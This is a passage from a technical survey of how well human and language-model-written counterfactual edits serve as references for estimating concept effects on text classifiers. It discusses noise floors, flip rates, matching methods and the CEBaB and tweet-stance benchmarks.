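Some of this disagreement comes from the raters, who also disagree with one another. A majority rating can jump by a whole star when one person changes their mind, so the comparison may overstate the noise in the edits. Scoring both versions of each double edit with a classifier would remove this source of noise, because a classifier always gives the same text the same score.

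Comparing two editors' versions of the same text can't reveal habits the editors share. If both replace the hotel with loud noise, their versions will agree perfectly even though both are wrong.

### How editing errors affect the scores

Write τ for the true effect of a change on the classifier's output and h for the error that the edit introduces. The reference effect is then

r = τ + h

Even a flawless editor would have some error in this sense, because an edit uses only one of the many possible wordings.

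Now consider a perfect explanation method, which always returns τ. Its error on a pair is |τ − r| = |h|, so its average error is E|h| instead of zero. This is a noise floor: no method can be expected to score better unless it can predict the editors' errors. If h follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then

E|h| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

With σ = 0.5 stars, a perfect method would have an average error of about 0.40 stars. If both texts in a pair are edits, as in the Shorebreak example, both contribute an error and the average rises to about 0.56 stars.

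The average effect is far less sensitive to errors in individual pairs. CEBaB has 898 pairs in which the food is negative in one text and positive in the other. If the pairs' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.5/√898 ≈ 0.017 stars. In practice it will be somewhat larger because some pairs share a text, but even with the equivalent of 450 independent pairs it would be only 0.024 stars.

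This calculation is different if editors share a habit. Suppose they tend to exaggerate, which makes every reference effect for this change 0.2 stars too large, in addition to the random error.

| Editing error | Average error of a perfect method on single pairs | Typical error of the mean over 898 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 0.40 | 0.017 |
| Random, plus 0.2 exaggeration | 0.43 | 0.20 |

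The shared habit makes the error of the mean about twelve times as large, and collecting more edits wouldn't reduce it. But the habit barely changes the error on single pairs. A benchmark that scores individual effects, as CEBaB does, could therefore have a substantial shared bias that doesn't show in its scores.

Random errors in the edits also make good and bad methods look more alike. Suppose one method's errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 stars and another's have a standard deviation of 0.5. Scored against the true effects, their average errors would be 0.20 and 0.40. Scored against edits whose errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5, they would be about 0.45 and 0.56. The better method still scores better if the editors' errors are unrelated to those of either method. But a method that has the same bias as the editors can score better than one that is closer to the truth.

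The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and because CEBaB's L2 scores use probabilities instead of stars, we can't use it to work out how much of those scores is due to the edits. We could estimate that from the double edits. Both versions have the same original and the same true effect, so the classifier's outputs on them differ by h₁ − h₂. If the errors are independent and normal, dividing the mean absolute difference by √2 gives the noise floor. With 176 double edits, the standard error of this estimate would be about 6% of its value. The estimate would still miss any error that both editors make.

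### The case for human edits

The best argument for human edits is that they don't depend on any model. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process because an editor who can see a model's output will start to target that model's weaknesses. This would be especially harmful in an explanation benchmark, because editors who watched the classifier might keep revising until its predicted rating changed, which would make the reference effects too large for that classifier. CEBaB's editors received only a review and a goal, so the same edits can be used for any classifier.

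The edits also come from many people. If one prolific worker had written most of them, that person's quirks could be mistaken for effects of food or service. Abraham and colleagues checked for this by training RoBERTa to identify which of the most productive workers wrote a text. It was right 14% of the time with ten candidates, against 10% for random guessing, and 11% with fifteen, against 7%. Individual style is barely detectable, so most individual quirks should average out. The test can't detect habits that all the workers share, because those don't distinguish one worker from another.

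Having five validators per text protects the aspect labels in a similar way. In 642 cases a worker happened to validate their own text, but removing these votes affected the majority label in only 24. So the labels rarely depend on editors approving their own work. They could still be wrong where validators share a questionable reading, as three did with the afternoon at Shorebreak.

These safeguards work well against random errors and individual quirks, so human edits are a better reference for average effects than for single reviews. They do little about habits the editors share, so an explanation method may agree with the edits partly because it mimics the editors. Toker and colleagues' benchmark replaces the editors with a known causal process, but its texts are synthetic. Human edits at least keep the reference separate from the language models that many explanation methods use to write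 their own counterfactuals.

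## How do model-written edits differ from human ones?

A language model can edit thousands of reviews in the time a crowdworker needs for a handful, so it is an obvious substitute for human editors. Researchers have mostly compared the two on the older task of flipping a label, judging the edits by the quality of the texts or by the accuracy of a classifier trained on them. These measures don't test whether an edit gives the right effect, but they do show where models edit differently from people.

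### How researchers score an edit

Suppose an editor has to make the review "The food was bland and I left hungry" positive. Here are four attempts.

| Edited review | Clearly positive? | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| The food was superb and I left happy | yes | 2 |
| The food was salty and I left hungry | no | 1 |
| The food was happy and I left superb | garbled | 2 |
| What a wonderful meal! I will be back | yes | 8 |

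An edit is valid if the new text has the intended label. Researchers usually measure this with a classifier and report the flip rate, the share of edits that change the predicted label as intended. A classifier that only counts positive words would accept a garbled review as positive if it contained enough of them.

Minimality is how little an edit changes the original text. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Some papers divide it by the length of the original, which gives 2/8 = 0.25 for the first edit and 8/8 = 1 for the last. The ratio exceeds 1 if the edit adds enough text.

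The standard measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low if a language model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it. For a text of n words or word pieces z₁, …, zₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) )

Most papers take the probabilities p from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Diversity is the distance between two edits of the same text. The first and last edits in the table differ by eight words.

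None of these measures shows whether an edit also changed other concepts. Minimality is a rough substitute, since an edit that changes fewer words is less likely to alter them. But the CEBaB edit that replaced a mention of a hotel with one of loud noise was short and still off-target.

Flip rates also depend on the classifier. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for methods that generate counterfactual texts, uses the 488 movie reviews that both experts and crowdworkers had edited. The experts' edits flipped a BERT classifier's prediction 81% of the time and the crowdworkers' edits 85% of the time. Nguyen et al. attribute most of the failures to flip to the classifier, which is plausible because human readers had assigned the intended label to about 94% of the expert edits.

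Anyone estimating effects should therefore not discard edits because they don't flip the explained model's prediction. Suppose changing the sentiment raises a classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.8 on 80% of reviews and by only 0.1 on the rest. The average effect is 0.66. If we keep only the edits that flip the prediction, we may get 0.8, because we've thrown out the reviews where the probability barely changes.

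### Movie reviews

*LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It tests six models on movie reviews, natural language inference and hate speech. The prompt contains a similar text with its human edit, followed by instructions to find the words that determine the label, choose replacements, and insert them. The table gives flip rates, with the distance relative to the original's length in brackets.

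| Editor | Movie reviews | Inference, premise edited | Inference, hypothesis edited | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% (0.14) | 59% (0.17) | 80% (0.19) | 87% (0.31) |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% (0.16) | 36% (0.15) | 42% (0.19) | 54% (0.16) |
| GPT-4 | 94% (0.29) | 57% (0.28) | 66% (0.21) | 77% (0.49) |
| Llama-2 7B | 78% (0.64) | 41% (0.36) | 39% (0.28) | no edits |
| Llama-2 70B | 93% (1.37) | 41% (0.21) | 47% (0.23) | no edits |
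| Mistral 7B | 95% (1.06) | 38% (0.36) | 44% (0.46) | 67% (0.69) |
| Mistral 56B | 95% (0.57) | 27% (0.23) | 32% (0.21) | 70% (0.56) |

All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models may well fail less often. The differences between these models' edits and human ones are more interesting than their failure rates.

On movie reviews, four of the six models flipped the classifier's prediction more often than people did. A likely reason is that the models' edits were easier to classify, because they expressed the new opinion more bluntly or kept less of the old text. Their edits probably didn't have the right label more often, since nearly all the human edits had it too. The distances fit this explanation, since these four models changed at least twice as much of the review as people did. Llama-2 70B's average distance was greater than the length of the original, which can only happen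 if the model often added a lot of text. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had a flip rate and distance close to those of the experts, who scored 81% and 0.16.

The results also depend on the prompt. *CEval* used Llama-2 with a simpler, one-example prompt, and the model's edits flipped only 70% of the predictions. They still changed far more of the review than human edits did, with an average distance of 74 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 29 for experts and 25 for crowdworkers.

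Llama-2's edits scored better than human ones on fluency, with a lower perplexity (41, against 56 for experts and 52 for crowdworkers). ChatGPT rated grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5, giving Llama-2 an average of 3.14, experts 2.96 and crowdworkers 2.93. A second language model, Mistral 7B, also put Llama-2 first on all three. But all these measures come from language models, which may favour text that resembles their own. Even if the edits are smoother, this isn't clearly an advantage for estimating effects. When the original is a rough draft and the edit is polished, the classifier's output may change because of the polish.

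The diversity scores suggest that much of what Llama-2 changed in a text was the same in both of its edits. Two edits that change entirely different words are roughly as far from each other as the sum of their distances from the original. For the experts and crowdworkers, this sum is 29 + 25 = 54 tokens, and their edits were 39 tokens apart, or about 70% of the sum. Llama-2's edits were 62 tokens apart at temperature 1.0, which makes the model's word choice fairly random, but this is only about 40% of the sum of 148. At temperature 0.2, the edits were just 28 tokens apart, or about 20%, while the other measures hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the distances from the original cover only edits that flipped the label.

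Edits from a single model share its quirks, as edits from a single person would, and collecting more of them doesn't average those quirks out. If the model tends to add an enthusiastic closing sentence to every positive review, generating ten versions of each review won't remove the effect of that sentence.

### Inference and relations between words

Changing the sentiment of a review is relatively easy because many of its words carry an opinion and there are many ways to make it positive. Replacing "terrible" with "great" is usually most of the edit. In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate. Suppose the premise is "A man is asleep on a bench" and the hypothesis is "A man is resting". Changing the hypothesis to "A man is lying down" replaces the important word but leaves the hypothesis true. An editor could write "A man is jogging" to contradict the premise.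 A neutral hypothesis has to be something that may or may not be true given the premise, such as "A man is resting after work".

Models did worse at this than people. GPT-4 nearly matched people when editing the premise (57% against 59%) but was 14 points behind when editing the hypothesis, and the other models were at least 33 points behind. Part of the difficulty is the neutral label. *CREST* (2023), which masks important words and fills the gaps with a small language model, left out neutral examples because their meaning is subtle.

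Relation extraction, in which a model identifies how two named things in a sentence are related, imposes even tighter constraints. To change the relation in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" from place of birth to place of work, an editor has to keep both names and express exactly the new relation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, found language models promising on most tasks but weak on this one. They attribute the weakness to the models' limited skill at the task itself, the constraints imposed by the names, and a built-in selection bias. Limited skill probably affects edits for other tasks too. A model that can't reliably tell whether one sentence follows from another will also struggle to write one that does.

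In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) found a similar divide without using human edits. They took 1,000 texts each from SST-2, which consists of short sentences from movie reviews, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With a simple instruction, GPT-4-Turbo's edits flipped a BERT classifier's prediction for 88% of the movie sentences but only 42% of the question pairs. With a more elaborate prompt that first asked for the important words, the figures were 85% and 26%.

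CLOSS, an older method that uses the classifier's gradients to search for word substitutions, reached 96% and 99%. Its edits were less fluent, with a median perplexity of 489 on the movie sentences, compared with 277 for GPT-4-Turbo with the simple instruction. McAleese and Keane conclude that language models write more plausible edits but often fail to produce valid ones, and they recommend combining the two approaches.

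That conclusion makes sense for counterfactual explanations, but it is much less clear that CLOSS did better for effect estimation. CLOSS can keep trying substitutions until the prediction changes, whether or not the meaning has changed. When a GPT-4-Turbo edit fails to flip the prediction, either the edit is bad or the classifier has missed a real change in meaning. If the classifier missed a real change, the small change in output correctly measures the effect.

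A model can also change too much because it adds details that usually appear together. In *CoBe*, a benchmark for text editing, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues distinguish counterfactual editing, which requires understanding cause and effect, from associational generation, in which a model produces a similar text of the kind that accompanies the new condition in its training data. Asked to make the lobster terrible, such a model might also make the service slow, because reviewers who complain about the food often complain about the service. The edit would read naturally, but it would bring back the confounding that counterfactual texts are meant to remove.

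### Sexism and hate speech

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared existing human edits of sexist and hateful texts with edits by ChatGPT, Flan-T5 (a smaller model trained to follow instructions) and Polyjuice. People checked whether the model edits changed the label. Polyjuice, published in 2021, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and their edits. Its users can choose a type of change, such as negation, but not a target label. In its developers' tests, it failed to flip the label 40–63% of the time, depending on the task.

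Two of the paper's authors labelled 100 edits from each model for each task without looking at the originals. ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. Over all three models the failure rates were 57% and 70%, so Flan-T5 and Polyjuice together failed about 79% and 84% of the time. In one case, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is just as sexist. The human edits had an advantage in this comparison because the teams that collected them had already removed invalid ones.

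Failed edits like these bias the estimated average effect toward zero. If making a text non-sexist would lower a classifier's toxicity score by 0.50 on average, and 14% of the edits change nothing relevant, the estimate will be about 0.86 × 0.50 = 0.43. With a failure rate of 42%, it would be 0.29. People can remove these edits without causing the problem described earlier, as long as they judge the text and ignore the classifier's output.

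ChatGPT's successful edits could still be a poor basis for estimating effects. For example, it changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." This edit removed the dislike along with the sexism. If a toxicity classifier gives the new sentence a lower score, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to each change.

The edit distances suggest that ChatGPT may often change more of a text than it needs to. Its edits changed 11.6 tokens on average for sexism and 14.5 for hate speech, while human edits changed 2.4 and 6.7. Polyjuice changed only 1.7 in both tasks, which helps explain why it so often left the label unchanged.

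Safety training makes some edits harder for models than for human editors. Llama-2 produced no usable hate speech edits for Nguyen and colleagues because of its safety mechanism. Sen and colleagues got 5,679 attempts at a hateful version from ChatGPT for 5,759 non-hateful texts, though many of its edits didn't achieve their goal. If a model adds hate less reliably than it removes it, effects estimated from its edits will be weaker for adding hate, for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

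### Too much or too little

A model that changes more of a text tends to flip the text's label more often. GPT-4 changed more of the text than GPT-3.5 and had a higher flip rate in every column of the table above. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Llama-2 70B matched the 7B version's flip rate on edited premises while changing less. But a study of newer models found a sharp trade-off between flipping labels and keeping edits small.

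In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to edit inputs so that their own predictions would change. The inputs were short descriptions of a person or house, built from two to four facts such as age and level of education. For example, a model had to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and then revise the description so that it would give the opposite answer. Mayne and colleagues collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they could check whether an edit worked and find the smallest edit that would have worked. This is practically impossible for free text, because there are too many possible edits.

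When the request didn't mention the size of the edit, the edits nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. All of o3's edits flipped its prediction, but on the house data they overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the full range of the data. When asked for a house it would price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time.

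When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The valid edits were close to minimal, but averaged over all models and datasets, only 15% exactly matched a smallest sufficient edit. With Llama 3.3 70B on the house data, twenty wordings of each request gave much the same result. More capable models weren't consistently better, and neither were models trained to reason at length before answering.

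These results don't apply directly to editing reviews. Mayne and colleagues had no human comparison, and a person might be no better at locating the point where their own judgment would change. An editor told to criticize the food also doesn't need to know where any classifier's prediction flips. Still, the results suggest a risk in instructions such as "change only the food and keep everything else the same". A model might follow them by replacing "superb" with "decent", a much weaker change than a human editor would make. Without the restriction, the same model might rewrite half the review. The first edit could make the effect of food look too small, and the second could mix it with other effects.

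### Edits as training data

Some researchers compare edits by adding them to a classifier's training data, as Nguyen and colleagues did for all their models. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent, using the best model for each column.

| Edits added to the training data | Movie reviews (human-edited test set) | Inference (unedited test set) | Hate speech (unedited test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
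| None | 91.7 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Human | 95.9 | 76.7 | 94.3 |
| Best model | 95.3 (Llama-2 7B) | 63.5 (GPT-4) | 70.3 (GPT-3.5) |

Model edits were almost as useful as human ones for movie reviews, even though the test used crowdworkers' edits, which favoured training on human edits. For natural language inference, adding model edits made the classifier worse by 8 to 23 points. Wrong labels are a likely cause, because the models often failed to produce the intended relation. The benefit of human edits may come partly from the extra data, because the classifier trained without edits had fewer examples.

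Other results are less discouraging for inference. According to the survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024), Li and colleagues found that model edits could reduce a small classifier's reliance on accidental features in both sentiment analysis and inference. In their work on harmful language, Sen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a mix of original and edited texts and tested it on data from other sources. For hate speech, human edits gave the best results, and ChatGPT's were a close second among the individual sources of edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and model edits worked best.

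Models can rank very differently on flip rate and on usefulness for training. On movie reviews, Llama-2 7B had the lowest flip rate of the six models but produced the most useful training data, while Mistral 56B had the highest flip rate and produced the least useful. The differences in accuracy are under two points and partly noise, but they give no sign that a higher flip rate makes better training data. Smaller edits tended to help. The rank correlation between closeness to the original and accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.60 across the three tasks.

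Either ranking could differ from a ranking by effect accuracy. For example, edits that all exaggerate the new sentiment could be excellent for training a classifier to recognize sentiment but make every effect estimate too large.

### Can another model check the edits?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a second language model could filter out failed edits. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human edits with either the correct label or a wrong one, and asked whether the text matched the label. Both models did well on movie reviews. On inference, GPT-3.5 mostly accepted the label whether it was right or wrong, and GPT-4 still accepted about 40% of the wrong ones. The models did better when asked to choose a label without being shown one. GPT-4 also tended to rate its own edits above those of others, perhaps because its safety training led it to score texts without harmful content higher.

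In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) examined which models are best suited to judging whether an edit flips the label. Their user study used edits by five models, 45 from each of three datasets covering news topics, movie sentences and inference. Even the best judge models' verdicts were far from the human ones, and the paper concludes that a fully automated process may need human intervention. For effect estimation, a judge would have the harder task of determining whether anything besides the intended concept had changed.

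## Do model-written edits give the same effect estimates as human edits?

Gat and colleagues had language models edit CEBaB's reviews toward the same goals that the crowdworkers had been given, ran five classifiers on both sets of edits, and measured how far apart the resulting effect estimates were. The estimates from model edits differed from those from human edits, but they were much closer than estimates from matched reviews. When ChatGPT made the edits from plain instructions, the average gap for BERT was equivalent to moving a third of the classifier's probability from one star rating to another.

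### Telling the model what to keep

The prompt has to name the concept to change, its new value, and the concepts to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues take the list of fixed concepts from a causal graph. The list includes the confounders, so an edit that changes the food must preserve what the review says about service, ambiance and noise. The overall star rating is not on the list because it is partly a consequence of the food. If it were held fixed, an editor who made the food terrible would need to add praise for something else.

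Mediators are harder for a model to handle. In one example, a patient describes a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and the causal graph allows the cough to cause the sore throat. GPT-4 was asked to make the cough milder. It kept the sore throat fixed when the prompt told it to. When the prompt instead mentioned that a cough can affect the throat, one edit barely changed the sore throat and another reduced it to "a slight soreness". Either result is plausible for one patient, but the estimated average total effect will be right only if the model eases the sore throat as often as a milder cough would. Gat and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

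The CEBaB experiments tested three ways of generating edits: prompting ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with the instruction alone, prompting it with the instruction and three human edits of the same aspect as examples, and training T5-base, a much smaller model, on the human edits in CEBaB's inclusive training set.

The explained models were DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained only on original reviews, and two sizes of Llama-2, which rated the reviews without special training. The scores are averages over 24 concept changes, six for each aspect.

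### How matching works

Matching uses existing reviews instead of writing new ones. Suppose we want to know how a classifier would rate the lobster review if the waiter were friendly. We collect existing reviews that praise the service, convert them and the lobster review into vectors, and pick the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the lobster review's. We then use this match in place of an edited review. In top-k matching, we estimate the effect with each of the k most similar reviews and average the k estimates.

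The hard part is choosing vectors that are close together when the texts are similar in the right respects. Gat and colleagues trained an encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors, using four kinds of text for each review. These are their examples for the friendly waiter.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct rewrite | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
| Valid match | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
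| Wrong rewrite | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Invalid match | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

ChatGPT wrote both the correct and the wrong rewrites. The wrong ones change a different aspect, here by removing the decor. They are useful in training because they share so many words with the original that an ordinary similarity measure would rank them near the top.

Training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when a review is close to the texts in one set P and far from those in another set N:

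loss = −log [ Σ_P exp(s/τ) / ( Σ_P exp(s/τ) + Σ_N exp(s/τ) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between the review and a text in the set, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the loss weights the most similar texts. Gat and colleagues add up six such losses to train the encoder to rank the four kinds of text in the order of the table. They first use separate classifiers to remove supposedly correct rewrites that also changed another aspect.

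They compared this encoder with six simpler ways to choose a match. All of them search about 730 original reviews for one with the desired value.

- Random matching takes any review with that value.
- Propensity matching predicts how likely each text is to have the new value, and chooses the review whose predicted probability is closest to the original's.
- The sampled-review baseline from CEBaB also requires the other three aspects to have the same labels.
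- Two methods use the vectors of existing encoders, RoBERTa and a sentence encoder trained to recognize similar meanings.
- The last one uses the sentence encoder after further training to predict star ratings.

### Errors on CEBaB

The table gives the L2 error for BERT and the average error over all three distances and all five classifiers. It gives both for estimates that use one edited or matched text and for estimates that use ten.

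| Method | BERT, one text | Average, one text | BERT, ten texts | Average, ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Sampled-review baseline | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa vectors | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
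| Sentence encoder | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Sentence encoder trained on ratings | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Random matching | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Propensity matching | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

A single rewrite by any of the three generators beats ten matches found by any matching method, but rewriting is slower. ChatGPT takes about four minutes to explain 100 reviews, while learned matching takes about a quarter of a second.

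The encoder trained on star ratings does no better on average than random matching when each uses one text, probably because it places reviews with similar ratings close together and so tends to find a match with the same rating as the original. The estimated effect is then too small, even though the match has the right concept value. Propensity matching probably fails because a review that criticizes the service has a very low predicted probability of praising it, so the closest candidates are the ones whose praise is hardest to recognize.

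Learned matching did almost as well when Gat and colleagues trained the encoder without any ChatGPT rewrites. Its average L2 error rose from 0.65 to 0.66. When they added the human edits to the candidates, the average error over all distances fell from 0.52 to 0.09. They take this as a sign that learned matching could beat generation. But the human edits are also the reference, so the 0.09 mainly shows that the encoder can find the right answer when it is among the candidates.

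The ranking of the generators is hard to interpret. T5 may have ranked above ChatGPT because it learned to edit better, or because it learned the habits of the crowdworkers whose edits served as the reference. Showing ChatGPT three human edits could also have helped for either reason.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining error is the models' fault. The human and model estimates both subtract the classifier's output on the same original, so that output cancels:

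[f(model edit) − f(x)] − [f(human edit) − f(x)] = f(model edit) − f(human edit)

The error therefore measures only how differently the classifier scores the two edits. The natural comparison for the 0.47 is the difference between the classifier's scores for two people's edits of the same review. That difference could be calculated from CEBaB's double edits, but Gat and colleagues don't report it.

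### Why averaging helps only so much

Averaging over ten texts lowered the average error of every method, because the peculiarities of individual reviews partly cancel out. Random matching with ten texts had a lower error (0.54) than the sampled-review baseline with a single match (0.58).

For matching, a larger k also means using less similar reviews. When Gat and colleagues varied k for DistilBERT, learned matching did best with around 20 matches. With 100, its error was as high as with one.

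Rewrites don't have this problem, since each one starts from the same review. Suppose the gap between one rewrite and the human edit is b + u, where b is the same for all rewrites of a review and u varies randomly with standard deviation σ. The mean squared gap after averaging k rewrites is then

b² + σ²/k

If b, the part of the gap that stays constant across rewrites, were zero, averaging ten rewrites would reduce a gap of 0.47 to about 0.47/√10 ≈ 0.15. With the plain instruction, ChatGPT's gap fell only to 0.42. If we treat the average distances as root mean squares, b must account for about three quarters of the squared gap. It includes habits that ChatGPT repeats in all ten rewrites, but also any error in the human edit, because all ten are compared with the same edit.

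### Ranking concepts correctly

Gat and colleagues also propose a condition that any faithful explanation should meet: it should rank one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. More precisely, for changes C₁ and C₂ with expected explanation scores S₁ and S₂ and true average effects T₁ and T₂,

S₁ > S₂ if and only if T₁ > T₂

This condition doesn't require the scores to have the right size, so it can apply to methods that report importance on an arbitrary scale. Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy's order-faithfulness metric on it for this reason.

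To prove that counterfactual texts can meet the condition, Gat and colleagues assume that the classifier's output on an approximate counterfactual equals its output on the true one plus an error that averages zero. Over many texts, the errors cancel, so the expected estimate for each change equals its true average effect, and the expected estimates are therefore in the right order.

The assumption does nearly all the work. Nothing in the proof shows that ChatGPT's errors, or a crowdworker's, average zero. If the estimates for the two changes have biases b₁ and b₂, then S₁ = T₁ + b₁ and S₂ = T₂ + b₂. When T₁ is larger than T₂, the ranking is only correct if

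b₂ − b₁ < T₁ − T₂

For example, suppose praising the food raises a classifier's rating by 0.50 stars and praising the service raises it by 0.40. If model-written edits exaggerate both effects by 0.15, the estimates are 0.65 and 0.55, and the ranking is still correct. If they exaggerate only the effect of praising the service, the estimates are 0.50 and 0.55, and the ranking is wrong. So bias can change the ranking only if it differs between concepts. Even without bias, the proof only covers expected scores, so estimates from a small sample can get the order wrong.

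The other half of the theorem is that methods without counterfactuals can't always meet the condition. Gat and colleagues consider methods that use only the texts, the classifier's outputs on them, and the value of one concept at a time. They show how to add a hidden common cause that reverses the order of two effects without changing any of these data. A method that relies only on the data gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

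In the simpler case of the coloured bars, if every horizontal bar were red and every vertical one green, we couldn't tell from a record of bars and predictions whether the network was responding to colour or to orientation. We would have to recolour a bar to find out. Matching doesn't fully solve this problem, because an unlabelled confounder can bias the errors of matched texts in one direction.

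The CEBaB results measure error in individual effects, so they don't test the theorem, which is about average effects. Even with an L2 error of 0.47 on single reviews, human and model edits could give very similar average effects if most of that error is random and averages out.

### Tweets with a model-written reference

To check their conclusions, Gat and colleagues built a second dataset from 4,000 tweets about five topics, including abortion and climate change. The classifiers predict whether a tweet supports, opposes or is neutral toward its topic. The concepts are the writer's age, gender and job, so an edit might make a tweet sound as if a farmer had written it.

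GPT-4, rather than people, wrote all the reference edits. It first rewrote 70% of the tweets to fit an assigned profile, then wrote six counterfactuals for each of the 500 test tweets. ChatGPT wrote the edits for the generation method. As a harder test of matching, all the candidates for each tweet came from other topics.

Generation again had a lower error than learned matching, averaging 0.39 against 0.59 over the three distances, both classifiers, and one or ten texts. Gat and colleagues conclude that their findings are robust, but note that the reference is also model-generated.

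The individual distances support a weaker conclusion. For a RoBERTa classifier trained on stance labels from GPT-4, the L2 error was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.46 for learned matching. But their cosine distances were 0.74 and 0.84 respectively, and guessing would give about 1. ChatGPT's estimates were close in size to GPT-4's but often pointed in quite different directions. The L2 errors may be low mainly because the effects were small. GPT-4 labelled 65% of the tweets neutral, compared with 26% in the original data, which weakened the link between the writer's profile and the label. For a DistilBERT classifier trained on the original labels, where this link was stronger, ChatGPT's cosine distance was still 0.65, far worse than on CEBaB.

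An example from this dataset also shows how two models could make the same mistake. GPT-4 had to rewrite a teenage girl's tweet as a farmer's. It added that she was "out in the fields", which fits the goal, but it also changed "OMG" to "Gosh" and "stepmom" to "ma", which makes the writer sound older or like a stereotypical farmer. If ChatGPT associates farmers with the same language, its edits will agree with GPT-4's, and the benchmark will count the stereotype as part of the true effect of being a farmer.

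### Training explainers on human edits

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, tested more directly what human edits add. A causal proxy model is a copy of the explained classifier, trained further to predict the original classifier's output on an edited review. It takes only the original review and a signal such as "food becomes negative" as input. It can then estimate the effect of a change without anyone writing the edit.

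In one version, the signal is a special token added to the review. In the other, Wu and colleagues replace part of the proxy's internal representation with the corresponding part from another review that has the desired value. This replacement forces the proxy to store information about each concept in a known place.

They trained both versions on two kinds of pairs. One set had 19,684 pairs created by CEBaB's human editors. The other had 74,574 pairs of original reviews by different diners, sampled so that the labels differed in only one aspect. They also used both kinds of pairs as prompt examples for GPT-3, which wrote its own edits, and as extra training data for S-Learner, the regression on aspect labels. The table lists errors on CEBaB's test set as L2, cosine and norm distances, in that order.

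| Explainer | Explained classifier | Sampled pairs | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with added token | BERT | 0.63, 0.46, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.24 |
| Proxy with replaced representation | LSTM | 0.64, 0.50, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.36 |
| GPT-3 | LSTM | 0.76, 0.57, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.44, 0.30 |
| S-Learner | BERT | 0.74, 0.63, 0.53 | 0.73, 0.60, 0.52 |

Human pairs gave better results than model-written pairs, even though there were only about a quarter as many. S-Learner hardly benefited, which is unsurprising because it reduces every review to four labels and discards most of what the edits preserve.

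GPT-3 gained the most from having human pairs in its prompt instead of sampled ones. A sampled pair consists of two unrelated reviews, so GPT-3 may well have learned to write a new review instead of editing the original. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the prompts contained six human pairs but four sampled ones. Still, the same model can apparently edit well or poorly depending on the examples in its prompt.

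Wu and colleagues conclude that an explainer's performance depends on the quality of its counterfactual training data. Human edits are cleaner than sampled reviews because they keep the restaurant, the diner and much of the wording the same. But the same group of crowdworkers produced both the human training pairs and the test reference, so a proxy that learned their habits would score better, as T5 would have in the later comparison. Separating this effect from that of data quality would require a reference that these crowdworkers had no part in.

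### What agreement can show

Let t be the true effect of a change, and let h and m be the errors from the human and the model edit. The two estimates are t + h and t + m, and the gap between them is

(t + m) − (t + h) = m − h

Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the true effect and any error that both edits share. Suppose the true effect is zero, but the human and the model make the same off-target change, which raises the classifier's rating by 0.5 stars. Both estimates are then 0.5 stars, so they agree even though they are wrong.

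Human and model edits probably share most errors only in part. Suppose their errors, h and m, each average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, with correlation ρ between them. The root mean square of the gap, h − m, is then 0.5 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error of each estimate | Typical gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
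| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

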